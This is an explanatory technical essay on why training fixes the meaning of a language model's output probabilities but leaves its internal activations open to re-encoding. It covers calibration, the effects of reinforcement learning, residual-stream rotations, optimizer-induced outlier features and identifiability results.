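# Why training makes a model's outputs easier to interpret than its internal activations

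## The claim, and how a loss gives an output its meaning

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every item that could come next. In between, it computes many intermediate vectors of numbers, called its *activations*. The probabilities are fairly easy to interpret. For example, 0.7 for the word "Paris" means that the model gives "Paris" a 70% chance of coming next. A vector of several thousand numbers from the middle of the network has no such obvious interpretation, even though the network computes the 0.7 from it.

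One explanation for the difference is training. Developers train a language model by scoring its outputs against real text, and they usually do not score its activations against anything. On this account, the scoring determines what an output number means, while the middle of the network can use any internal code that produces good outputs. The account is mostly right but needs some qualification, partly because most current models also go through reinforcement learning, which removes some of the meaning that text prediction gave their outputs.

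### From token to probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the design as a stack of blocks with an encoding step below and a prediction step on top. Text enters as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with its vector from an embedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary token, and adds information about the token's position. The original 2017 transformer used vectors of 512 numbers; large models today use several thousand.

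This vector is the start of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feedforward layer, which works on one position at a time. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of papers about the inner workings of transformers, describes each layer as taking a linear projection of the stream as its input and adding a linear projection of its result back in. In the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector at "it" starts out the same as for any other "it", apart from position. Attention can then add information from "chicken" and "road", since the pronoun could still refer to either. A model may have 12 to 96 blocks or more, so the stream collects many additions.

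After the last block comes the *unembedding*, a matrix that turns the final vector into one score, or *logit*, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function converts the logits $u$ into probabilities $q$ that are positive and sum to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Here, *output* means both the probabilities and the text drawn from them.

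The entries of all these matrices, the model's weights, start out random. Training runs the model over real text and computes the *cross-entropy loss* at every position, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and large when it is near 0. Gradient descent works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with new text. A model that has had only this training is a *base model*.

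The loss depends only on the output probabilities and the tokens that actually came next. An output probability is therefore a *supervised quantity*, meaning that the loss contains a target for it and training pushes it towards that target. Activations also change during training, often a great deal, but the loss contains no target for them. Gradient descent changes them only because of their effect on the outputs.

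### Two strengths of the claim

The strong version of the claim about activations is that they have no meaning of their own, so a middle-layer vector means nothing until the unembedding has turned it into probabilities. The weak version is that activations do carry information about specific things, but training does not tie this information to a code people already know.

The strong version is hard to defend. If a model continues a story about a tired chicken differently from a story about a wide road, then some activation must differ between the two stories, and that difference is information about the story whether or not anyone can decode it. The strong version is right that networks with quite different activations can have exactly the same outputs, so the loss cannot favour one internal code over another for its meaning. The weak version is the one worth arguing about, and it already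 allows for this.

A forum post, *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics*, supports the weak version with a thought experiment. A programmer wants a model of the world that people can read, so they fix its dynamics to be a quantum chemistry simulator and let a search procedure choose only the starting state and a rule for reading predictions off the simulation. The programmer hopes to find a diamond by looking for carbon atoms in the right arrangement. But the simulator can carry out any computation, so the search may well settle on a starting state that contains a working computer running some better prediction program. The simulated atoms would then have nothing to do with the atoms of the real world.

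The post imagines a search with vast computing power, unlike gradient descent on a transformer, so its example shows what is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens. The post's smaller example is more realistic. Engineers named the vectors inside an attention layer "query", "key" and "value", but transformers trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) used the layer to add in Fourier space, which nobody had in mind when choosing the names. There are exceptions, such as the convolutional network, an older design for images. It can express only functions that treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture, so in that one respect training has to use the structure as its designers intended.

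### Why the loss is lowest at the true frequency

Suppose that in the training text a certain context precedes the token "Paris" 70% of the time and something else the other 30%. The model reports a probability $q$ for "Paris". Its average loss in this context is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Reporting 0.7 costs about 0.611 nats on average and reporting 0.9 costs about 0.765. The bolder report does better whenever "Paris" does follow (0.105 nats against 0.357), but it pays 2.303 nats instead of 1.204 in the remaining 30% of cases, and that more than cancels the gain. Excessive caution costs something as well: a report of 0.5 comes to 0.693. The slope of the curve, $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, is zero at $q = 0.7$ and nowhere else.

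The same holds for a whole vocabulary. Write $p_i$ for the true frequency of token $i$ in the context and $q_i$ for the model's probability. The average loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i \;=\; -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \;+\; \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The sum $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ is the entropy of the text, and changing the model does not affect it. The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $q$ is from $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ and $p$ match. This is because $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$, so the sum $\sum_i p_i \ln(q_i/p_i)$ is at most $\sum_i (q_i - p_i)$, which is at most zero. In the example, the divergence is the 0.154-nat difference in expected loss between reporting 0.9 and reporting 0.7.

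*How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network* (Xie, 2024) gives this derivation for classifiers in general. A language model is a classifier whose labels are the tokens in its vocabulary. The best possible output is the probability that an ideal observer who knows the process that generated the data would assign to each label after seeing the input. Each training example contains only one context and the token that followed it, so the 0.7 appears only in the average over examples.

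Logits have a slightly less fixed meaning than probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. A logit of 12 therefore means nothing on its own, but the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The constant is the only number left undetermined in each context, which is very little for a vector with an entry for every token in the vocabulary.

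Real training does not reach a perfect minimum, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an argument that needs only a local one. Suppose we take all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescale so that all probabilities sum to 1. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss in $s$ has the same size as the gap between the total probability the model gives those texts and their share of real text. Unless the gap is zero, a small change in $s$ would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore finish training with a small gap.

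Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the reasoning from single tokens to whole answers. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, counting all the ways of phrasing it, but on questions like this the answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from the favoured answer on all such questions would lower the loss. They prove that no change of this kind can lower the loss exactly when the model is *calibrated*, meaning that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other level of confidence. They assume that training finds these changes, and expect this to hold only where a model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts to write one.

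### Where this meaning runs out

All of this concerns averages over contexts that the training data cover. Xie tested the limits by training small networks to tell which of two bell curves a number came from, a problem where the correct probability is known. When the curves had equal width, the network's output nearly matched the correct probability after 100 updates. When one curve is wider, the correct probability crosses one half twice, and the second crossing lies far to the right, where there are hardly any data. The network still missed that crossing after 10,000 updates.

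Language has many such regions. Almost any passage of a few hundred words occurs at most once in the training text, so nobody can count what usually follows it. In practice people check calibration instead, which is a weaker test. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Kalai and colleagues note that a model giving equal probability to every possible text would pass their test even if it had learned nothing about the language. Good calibration is therefore evidence that an output number matches the actual frequency over some group of cases, but it does not show that the model has separated the cases as finely as the data would allow.

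The frequency is also a frequency of text, which can differ from how often something is true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites the finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. A model that has learned the wording of its training data perfectly will reproduce this. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the errors of base models even when the training text contains no mistakes. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should be expected to get at least about 20% of such birthdays wrong. With no pattern to learn from, a calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates, so a date drawn from that spread is usually false, even though the probabilities mean what the loss made them mean.

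### What reinforcement learning does to the number

After this *pretraining*, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good responses. That step still uses cross-entropy, so the output remains a forecast, now of what the writers of those examples would say. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes a complete response $y$, a grader gives it a reward $R(y)$, and training shifts the weights so that responses with high rewards become more likely. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) defines the quantity to maximise as the average reward over the responses the model produces. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) notes the oddity that the reward typically belongs to a whole response or turn, while training changes the probability of individual tokens.

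No target stands beside the output probability any more. The probability matters only as the rate at which the model tries each response. Return to the 70% case, and let a question have two candidate answers, A, which is right in 70% of cases like this one, and B, which is right in 30%. A right answer earns one point. A model that gives A with probability $q$ earns on average

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

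points. At $q = 0.7$ that is 0.58, and at $q = 1$ it is 0.70. The line rises all the way, so nothing holds the model at 0.7. What used to be a forecast has become a choice of action, and the best choice is to answer A every time.

In practice developers often penalize straying from the base model. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies each base-model probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Starting from 0.7 and 0.3, and using the average rewards above, the probability of A becomes about 0.78 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 0.99 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The final probability depends on a text frequency, a reward and an engineer's choice of $\beta$, so nobody can recover the frequency from it without knowing the other two.

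Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, that without a term to preserve variety, the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. This is too strong, because if a question has several correct responses, any split of probability between them earns full reward. But that hardly makes the probabilities easier to interpret. A 50/50 split and a 99/1 split score the same, so the reward leaves the probabilities undetermined, much as activations are from the start.

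The measurements mostly agree with the arithmetic. Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question they drew 50 responses, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly all well calibrated, even the small ones. Models with further training were often not, and most of those were overconfident. The most informative comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy were both better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. This suggests that the change of loss, rather than further training in itself, caused the miscalibration. Other factors matter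 too, since base models became *under*confident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering.

Results from individual models show the same pattern. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 histograms for GPT-4, in which the probabilities on multiple-choice letters were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward for correct answers alone, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts the gap between confidence and accuracy only where confidence is higher, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. That increase is modest and the test is small. The starting model had also already been fine-tuned, so much of the loss of calibration may have occurred before the experiment.

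Wagner and Abend think "damage" is the wrong word. They argue that a model whose job is to give the best answer should concentrate its probability on that answer, and that it is a "category error" to complain when this probability exceeds the chance of being right. The calculations above support their view for models trained by reinforcement learning. Wagner and Abend also expect something similar from a base model when its prompt calls for an answer instead of a continuation, but the evidence for this is less favorable. Nakkiran and colleagues prompted their base models with five worked questions and answers, and the models stayed calibrated, so the question format alone does not turn the forecast into a choice, at least on trivia and school mathematics.

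There is also evidence that training can change what a token's probability represents, as well as how sharp the probabilities are. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with their *aligned* versions, which were fine-tuned to give responses that people approve of. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to tokens such as "accept" and "reject" at 10,050 points where real people had made decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. The base model's probabilities correlated better with the human choices in 213 comparisons, and the aligned model's in 22. In one-shot games the result reversed. The aligned models were ahead by about four to one, and their predictions were closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium. Overconfidence alone would not explain a reversal, but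 it fits the paper's conclusion that aligned models predict the behaviour people endorse more than the behaviour they exhibit. Most of the aligned models had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

Reinforcement learning can also give a number a meaning, as long as the reward contains a target for it. Wagner and Abend recommend having a model state its probability as part of its answer, and Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to do so. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. This penalty, the Brier score, is a *proper scoring rule* like cross-entropy, meaning the average penalty is lowest when the stated number equals the true chance. If the true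 chance is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1.

| Training of the model in Damani and colleagues | Calibration error on HotpotQA, the training task | Average calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 |

In the middle row, plain reinforcement learning's apparent improvement on its home task came from better answers. The model trained for correctness alone was right 63.0% of the time there and 53.9% of the time elsewhere, and its errors of 0.37 and 0.46 are exactly what a model would get by claiming full confidence in every answer. Its stated confidence did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier term made the stated confidence informative and lowered accuracy only slightly,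 to 62.1%.

The target has to be the right one, though. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) scores the agreement among a model's sampled answers instead of a number that the model writes down. When this reward is used alone, a single correct answer among scattered wrong ones can get the lowest reward in its group because it agrees little with the other samples, and training then makes it less likely. Combining this reward with one for correctness fixes the problem.

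### Having a fixed meaning and being easy to understand

"Easier to interpret" can mean that a number has a fixed meaning, which comes from the loss, or that a person can easily understand it, which depends largely on the vocabulary, made of pieces of human writing. A language model's outputs usually have both properties, but the two can occur separately. A transformer trained on protein sequences with the same cross-entropy loss gives probabilities that are just as well defined, but most people couldn't make sense of them.

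Even in ordinary text, an output can have an exact meaning without being useful. Kalai and colleagues mention that a model may receive the name DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The probability of EEP after D has an exact meaning, but hardly anyone has a use for it. Readers more often want to know something like the chance that the model will answer "Paris", which is spread across "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital of France is Paris" and many other strings. No single output contains that chance, so Nakkiran and colleagues had to draw 50 responses and sort them.

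Reinforcement learning changes what a model's output numbers mean while leaving the text as readable as before, and often more so. Each number still belongs to the same token and still gives the rate at which the model will produce that token, because the sampling program uses it that way. But the number no longer corresponds to a frequency in the world's writing, and readers can't tell this from the text. Similarly, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer is in plain English whether or not it describes the computation that produced the answer.

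An activation may likewise be easy to understand without a fixed meaning, if the network happens to use a convenient code. Someone who reads a middle-layer vector as "about Paris" may well be right, but the evidence has to come from somewhere other than the loss. A reading that holds for one model may also fail for another with identical outputs.

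## Why hidden activations can be re-encoded without changing the output

Two networks with identical outputs and different activations are easy to construct. Suppose that one layer computes a vector $h$ and the next multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, so that the output is $Wh$. Choose any invertible matrix $A$, change the earlier layer so that it computes $Ah$ instead, and replace $W$ with $WA^{-1}$. The output is now

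$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) = Wh$$

which is what it was before. This holds for every input, so any loss that depends only on the outputs stays the same too, whether it is cross-entropy or a reward. A change like this, which alters how activations represent information but not what the network outputs, is a *re-encoding*.

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "Paris" and "Rome", and $W$ is the identity matrix. The first number in $h$ is then the logit of "Paris" and the second is the logit of "Rome". If $h = (2, 1)$, the softmax gives "Paris" 73%. Now let $A$ be a rotation by 90 degrees, which turns $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. The activation becomes $(-1, 2)$. Anyone who still reads the first number as the logit of "Paris" and the second as the logit of "Rome" will conclude that the model gives "Rome" 95%. But the next matrix is now the reverse rotation, which turns $(-1, 2)$ back into $(2, 1)$, so the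 network still gives "Paris" 73%.

The same re-encoding fails on the final logits because no later matrix can undo it. If it changes the logits to $(-1, 2)$, the loss still uses the first number as the score for "Paris". When the text continues with "Paris", the loss is 3.05 nats instead of 0.31, so training will push the numbers back into their assigned places.

The example makes hidden codes look easier to read than they are in a deep network. Anyone with the weights can use the new matrix to translate $(-1, 2)$ correctly, but in a deep network many nonlinear layers separate a middle activation from the output, and no single matrix translates it. The example also exaggerates the re-encoding problem, because a real transformer rules out most choices of $A$.

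### What a transformer allows

In the example, the next matrix multiplied $h$ directly. A transformer applies other operations between its matrices, and these must preserve the re-encoding for the output to stay the same.

Feedforward layers restrict re-encoding the most. Each one multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a function to every resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in between are the layer's *neurons*. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU leaves $(2, 1)$ unchanged. If we first rotate it by 90 degrees, ReLU receives $(-1, 2)$ and returns $(0, 2)$, and rotating back gives $(2, 0)$. The 1 is lost, and no later matrix can recover it. We can still swap the two neurons, because ReLU applies the same function to both, or triple a neuron's input and divide its outgoing weights by three. For GELU, a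 smoother function that many language models use, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that only reordering preserves the output. We can rotate the neurons after applying the function, but *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that the weights cannot fully absorb this rotation, so the network would need an extra operation every time it runs.

Attention heads allow more re-encodings. A head's value vectors go through a weighted average and then another matrix, so we can multiply them by any invertible matrix $A$ and absorb its inverse into that next matrix. Query and key vectors affect the output only through their dot product, so we can multiply the queries by an invertible matrix $M$ and the keys by its inverse transpose. But many models rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position, and $M$ has to commute with those rotations. If $M$ is itself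 a rotation, this leaves one free angle per pair of dimensions, so a head with 128 dimensions has 64 free angles, compared with 8,128 for an unrestricted rotation.

The residual stream lies between these cases. Each layer normalises the stream's vector before reading it. Recent models usually do this with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. Rotation preserves length, so rotating before normalising gives the same result as rotating afterwards. With stretching, the order matters. If we double the first coordinate of $(2, 1)$, scale the vector to length 1 and then halve the first coordinate, we get about $(0.49, 0.24)$, whereas scaling $(2, 1)$ directly gives about $(0.89, 0.45)$. The size of this error varies with the input, so no fixed matrix can correct it.

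Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that we can rotate the residual stream throughout the network without changing any output. If we multiply the embedding and every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation $Q$, we can compensate by multiplying every matrix that reads from it, including the unembedding, by $Q^{-1}$. Most models also have a learned *gain* for each coordinate, applied right after normalisation. These gains would break the symmetry because they treat coordinates differently, so we first fold them into the matrix that always follows. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and the matrices that write to the stream can absorb that step. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) lists bias terms as another obstacle, but they don't prevent this rotation, because Ashkboos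 and colleagues also rotate the biases that write to the stream.

| Part of the network | Re-encodings that leave every output unchanged |
|---|---|
| Neurons with GELU | Reordering |
| Neurons with ReLU | Reordering, and scaling each neuron by a positive number |
| Values within an attention head | Any invertible matrix |
| Queries and keys within a head | Any invertible matrix, or far fewer if the model marks positions by rotation |
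| Residual stream, with gains folded in | One rotation and one overall scale, shared by all layers |

The freedom in the last row is large, since a rotation of a 4,096-dimensional stream has about 8.4 million free angles. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied random rotations to a trained model of 200 million parameters. Its test loss of about 3.02 nats hardly changed, and the small differences came from rounding. Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to compress models. They rotated activations so that the least used directions came last, then deleted those directions. This removed 25% of the 66-billion-parameter model OPT-66B and lowered its performance on standard tasks by about 1%.

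In a standard transformer, the rotation in the last row must be shared by all layers. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the old vector also travels forward, through the *skip connection*. Suppose the stream holds $(2, 1)$ and a layer adds $(1, 0)$, giving $(3, 1)$. If the later layers use coordinates rotated by 90 degrees, they should receive $(-1, 3)$. We can change the layer's last matrix so that it writes the rotated update, $(0, 1)$, but the skip connection still delivers $(2, 1)$ in the old coordinates, and the sum is $(2, 2)$. The layer would instead have to write $(-3, 2)$, which cancels the old vector and adds a rotated copy of it along with the rotated update. It cannot do this exactly for all inputs, because normalisation has already removed the old vector's length. To use a different rotation for each block, Ashkboos and colleagues had to insert an extra matrix, which standard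 transformers lack, into every skip connection.

Unlike in the two-token example, nobody can rotate layer 20 of a transformer and leave the final dictionary as it was without changing the output. All layers share their coordinates with the unembedding, which is why it is worth trying the output dictionary on middle layers (the *logit lens*). But layers that share coordinates can still encode the same information differently. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted separate rotations because the directions in which activations varied most differed from block to block. A network can keep information about France in one direction early on and in another later, as long as some layer in between converts it. Unlike a simple change of coordinates, this conversion is something the network learns in training, and it uses some of the network's capacity.

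### How much separate training runs differ

These symmetries relate networks with exactly the same outputs. Models trained from different random weights never match exactly, but they might still be close to re-encodings of each other. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) tested this by mixing the weights of separately trained models. Mixing them directly usually gives a much worse model, as one would expect if each model had its own encoding. Li and Shen therefore first searched for re-encodings of both models that would make their weights compatible. The mixtures then had almost the same loss as the originals for language models of 160 million parameters, and only slightly higher loss for models with over a billion. This suggests that much of the difference between training runs is a difference in encoding. The evidence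 is somewhat indirect, because the search minimised the loss of the mixtures and did not check whether the two models' features corresponded.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes the stronger proposal, based on models up to Pythia-70m, that transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. It extends this to successive checkpoints of a single run, which would make an interpretation of earlier activations go out of date during training. Measurements on a somewhat larger model fit the proposal only partly. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, compared two runs of Pythia-160M and expressed the average mismatch as a fraction of the diameter of the space the representations occupy. It was 0.219 after the best reordering of coordinates, 0.150 after the best rotation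 and 0.131 after the best linear map. Rotation therefore removes about a third of the mismatch that remains after reordering.

### Why some coordinates stand out anyway

The architecture or the training procedure can single out certain coordinates, so a trained network does not always end up with an arbitrary member of the family of codes that give the same loss. Researchers say that a space with such coordinates has a *privileged basis*.

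Feedforward neurons are the clearest case because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which favors using a single neuron or a small group to detect a given thing. But interpretability researchers have often avoided neurons, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. Instead, they train *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and describe each activation as a combination of a few of them.

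Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with dictionary entries in Llama 3.1 8B on a task that requires choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing those neurons almost destroyed it. Dictionary entries did no better for the same number of units. However, using the feedforward layer's output, after its second matrix, required about 100 times as many units, and with an older ranking method, neurons still lagged somewhat behind the dictionaries. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons do well because of the elementwise function. The contrast with the layer's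 output fits this explanation, since that output lies in the residual stream's coordinates. Subject–verb agreement is a simple task, though, and needing few neurons for a task does not mean that each neuron has one meaning.

In large transformers, some coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times as large as any other, although the symmetry gives no reason for any coordinate to be special. Elhage and colleagues found that between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of their model had unusually large values. They measured the effect with *kurtosis*, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. If features pointed in random directions, an activation's coordinates should look like draws from a bell curve. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, and it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations.

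To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues first replaced LayerNorm with a version that works the same way in any rotated coordinates, but this made no difference. Next, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as ordinary ones, and their streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, so a transformer doesn't need special coordinates in the stream. By elimination, they suspected Adam, the standard optimizer for language models.

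Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradient usually is, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates. On the first step, the estimate equals the size of the current gradient, so dividing by it leaves only the sign. Ignoring the overall minus sign, a gradient of $(2, 1)$ produces a step of $(1, 1)$. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is about $(0.71, 2.12)$. Adam again steps by $(1, 1)$, but in the original coordinates that step is $(1.41, 0)$. The 90-degree rotation from the two-token example would not have changed the step, because it only swaps the coordinates and flips a sign.

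Caples and Neuhaus tested whether Adam causes the outliers by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent and momentum. With Adam, the kurtosis of the activations rose to more than 100 above the value for a bell curve. With gradient descent and momentum, it stayed at the bell-curve value throughout training, though the model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its running estimates in rotated coordinates, and the extreme activations almost disappeared. Together, these results are strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers.

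Adam can also make re-encoded networks learn different functions, even though re-encoding doesn't change the loss. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained transformers that initially computed the same function but had query and key weights that differed by a rotation. They remained equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, differed by 56%. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trains transformers worse when the whole parameter space is rotated. This is consistent with the rotated models of Elhage and colleagues training normally, because their rotations acted on activations between layers and did not mix unrelated weights.

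An unusually large coordinate need not have a recognisable meaning. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) looked for meaning in the stream coordinates of 12 language models. Using part of a set of 627 sentences, they matched each coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of another, then checked the matches on the remaining sentences. The average correlation was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 when they rotated one model's coordinates at random. The difference was small, but it appeared in every comparison, and also for linguistic properties such as how pleasant a word is or whether a sentence is grammatical. An optimised rotation did far better than the original coordinates in all these tests. In a separate comparison of models at different stages of training, the original coordinates' advantage over random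 rotations was close to zero at the start and grew during training. Reading the stream one coordinate at a time is therefore slightly better than reading random directions, but much worse than reading well-chosen ones.

Guda uses "privileged" in a different sense, for structure arranged around the unembedding direction of the token a model predicts. This direction lay 84 to 87 degrees from the axes along which the activations varied most. Guda considers these angles striking, although two random directions in several thousand dimensions are nearly always within three degrees of a right angle. If anything, the predicted token's direction is slightly closer to the main axes than expected by chance.

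### More features than dimensions

Even someone who knew the right rotation would probably not find one concept per coordinate. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is present, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. When the first two are present together, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. The scheme works well if features rarely occur together, which is plausible for most topics in text.

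Superposition would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things. It is a separate problem from re-encoding, since it concerns how features are packed together and would remain even if the coordinates were known. It also seems hard to remove through training. *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* recounts that researchers at Anthropic tried a new activation function meant to give each neuron a single meaning, and eventually gave up on it.

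### What identical outputs do determine

The re-encoding argument shows that outputs leave activations partly open. A group of theorems shows that, at the last layer, they leave open little else. The earliest of these for models like today's is in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), by Roeder and colleagues. Let $f(x)$ be the vector that a model computes for context $x$ just before the unembedding, and let $g(y)$ be the unembedding's vector for token $y$, so that the logit of $y$ is $f(x)\cdot g(y)$. Suppose a second model, with $f'$ and $g'$, gives exactly the same probabilities for every token in every context. Equal probabilities mean equal differences between logits, so for any reference token $y_0$

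$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big) = f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big)$$

If the vectors have $M$ dimensions, pick $M$ tokens whose differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ point in independent directions, and make these differences the columns of a matrix $L$. Do the same for the second model to get $L'$. The equations then become $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and therefore

$$f(x) = A f'(x), \quad\text{with } A = (L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top$$

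The same matrix $A$ works for every context. Any re-encoding at this layer must be linear. It can stretch as well as rotate, because there is no normalisation between $f(x)$ and the unembedding.

The proof assumes a *diversity condition*, meaning that the differences between token vectors span the whole space and so do the final vectors. Without it the conclusion can fail. If all the token vectors lay in one plane of a three-dimensional space, for example, the third coordinate of $f(x)$ would not affect the output and could vary freely. Language models should satisfy the condition easily, since they have many more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. The result implies that if a straight boundary separates two kinds of context in one model's final vectors, a straight boundary also separates them in the other's. *All or None* (2024) cites results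 of this kind as part of the reason simple linear patterns appear in so many language models.

Requiring exactly equal probabilities is a much more serious limitation. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even when no linear map relates their final vectors. In their construction, the models agree on the most likely token in each context but arrange the other tokens differently around it. Lengthening all the token vectors drives the top probability towards 1 in both models. The divergence approaches zero because hardly any probability is left for the tokens on which the models disagree, but the final vectors stay as different as before. Cross-entropy training minimises the KL divergence from the data, so a model's low loss on its own guarantees very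 little about how its final vectors encode information.

A sequel, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that similar logits do guarantee similar final vectors, up to a linear map. In principle, a small KL divergence also guarantees this if no token's probability ever falls below some minimum $\tau$. The squared distance between logits is then at most $4(\ln\tau)^2/\tau$ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least about 23 million and the guarantee has no practical value. In the paper's experiments, small image models trained to imitate a larger one by minimising KL divergence matched its predictions but lost much of the linear structure in its final vectors. Models trained to match its logits kept more of that structure.

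Middle layers are harder to analyze because the layers between them and the output are nonlinear, but Nelson and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for them. If training determines the network's outputs, and the later layers roughly preserve distances, then two optimally trained models have nearly the same middle activations up to rotation, reflection and shift. The error is proportional to $\sqrt{2L + L^2}$, where $L$ is zero if the later layers preserve local distances perfectly and grows as they distort them. The researchers acknowledge that this condition is difficult to test. It seems doubtful for language models, since their later layers discard a lot of information. "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" have almost the same next token, but a model needs quite different information to predict it in each case. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational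 Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) also stresses that many parameter settings can produce the same function, each with its own geometry in the hidden layers. For example, scaling a ReLU neuron changes the distances between activations but not the output.

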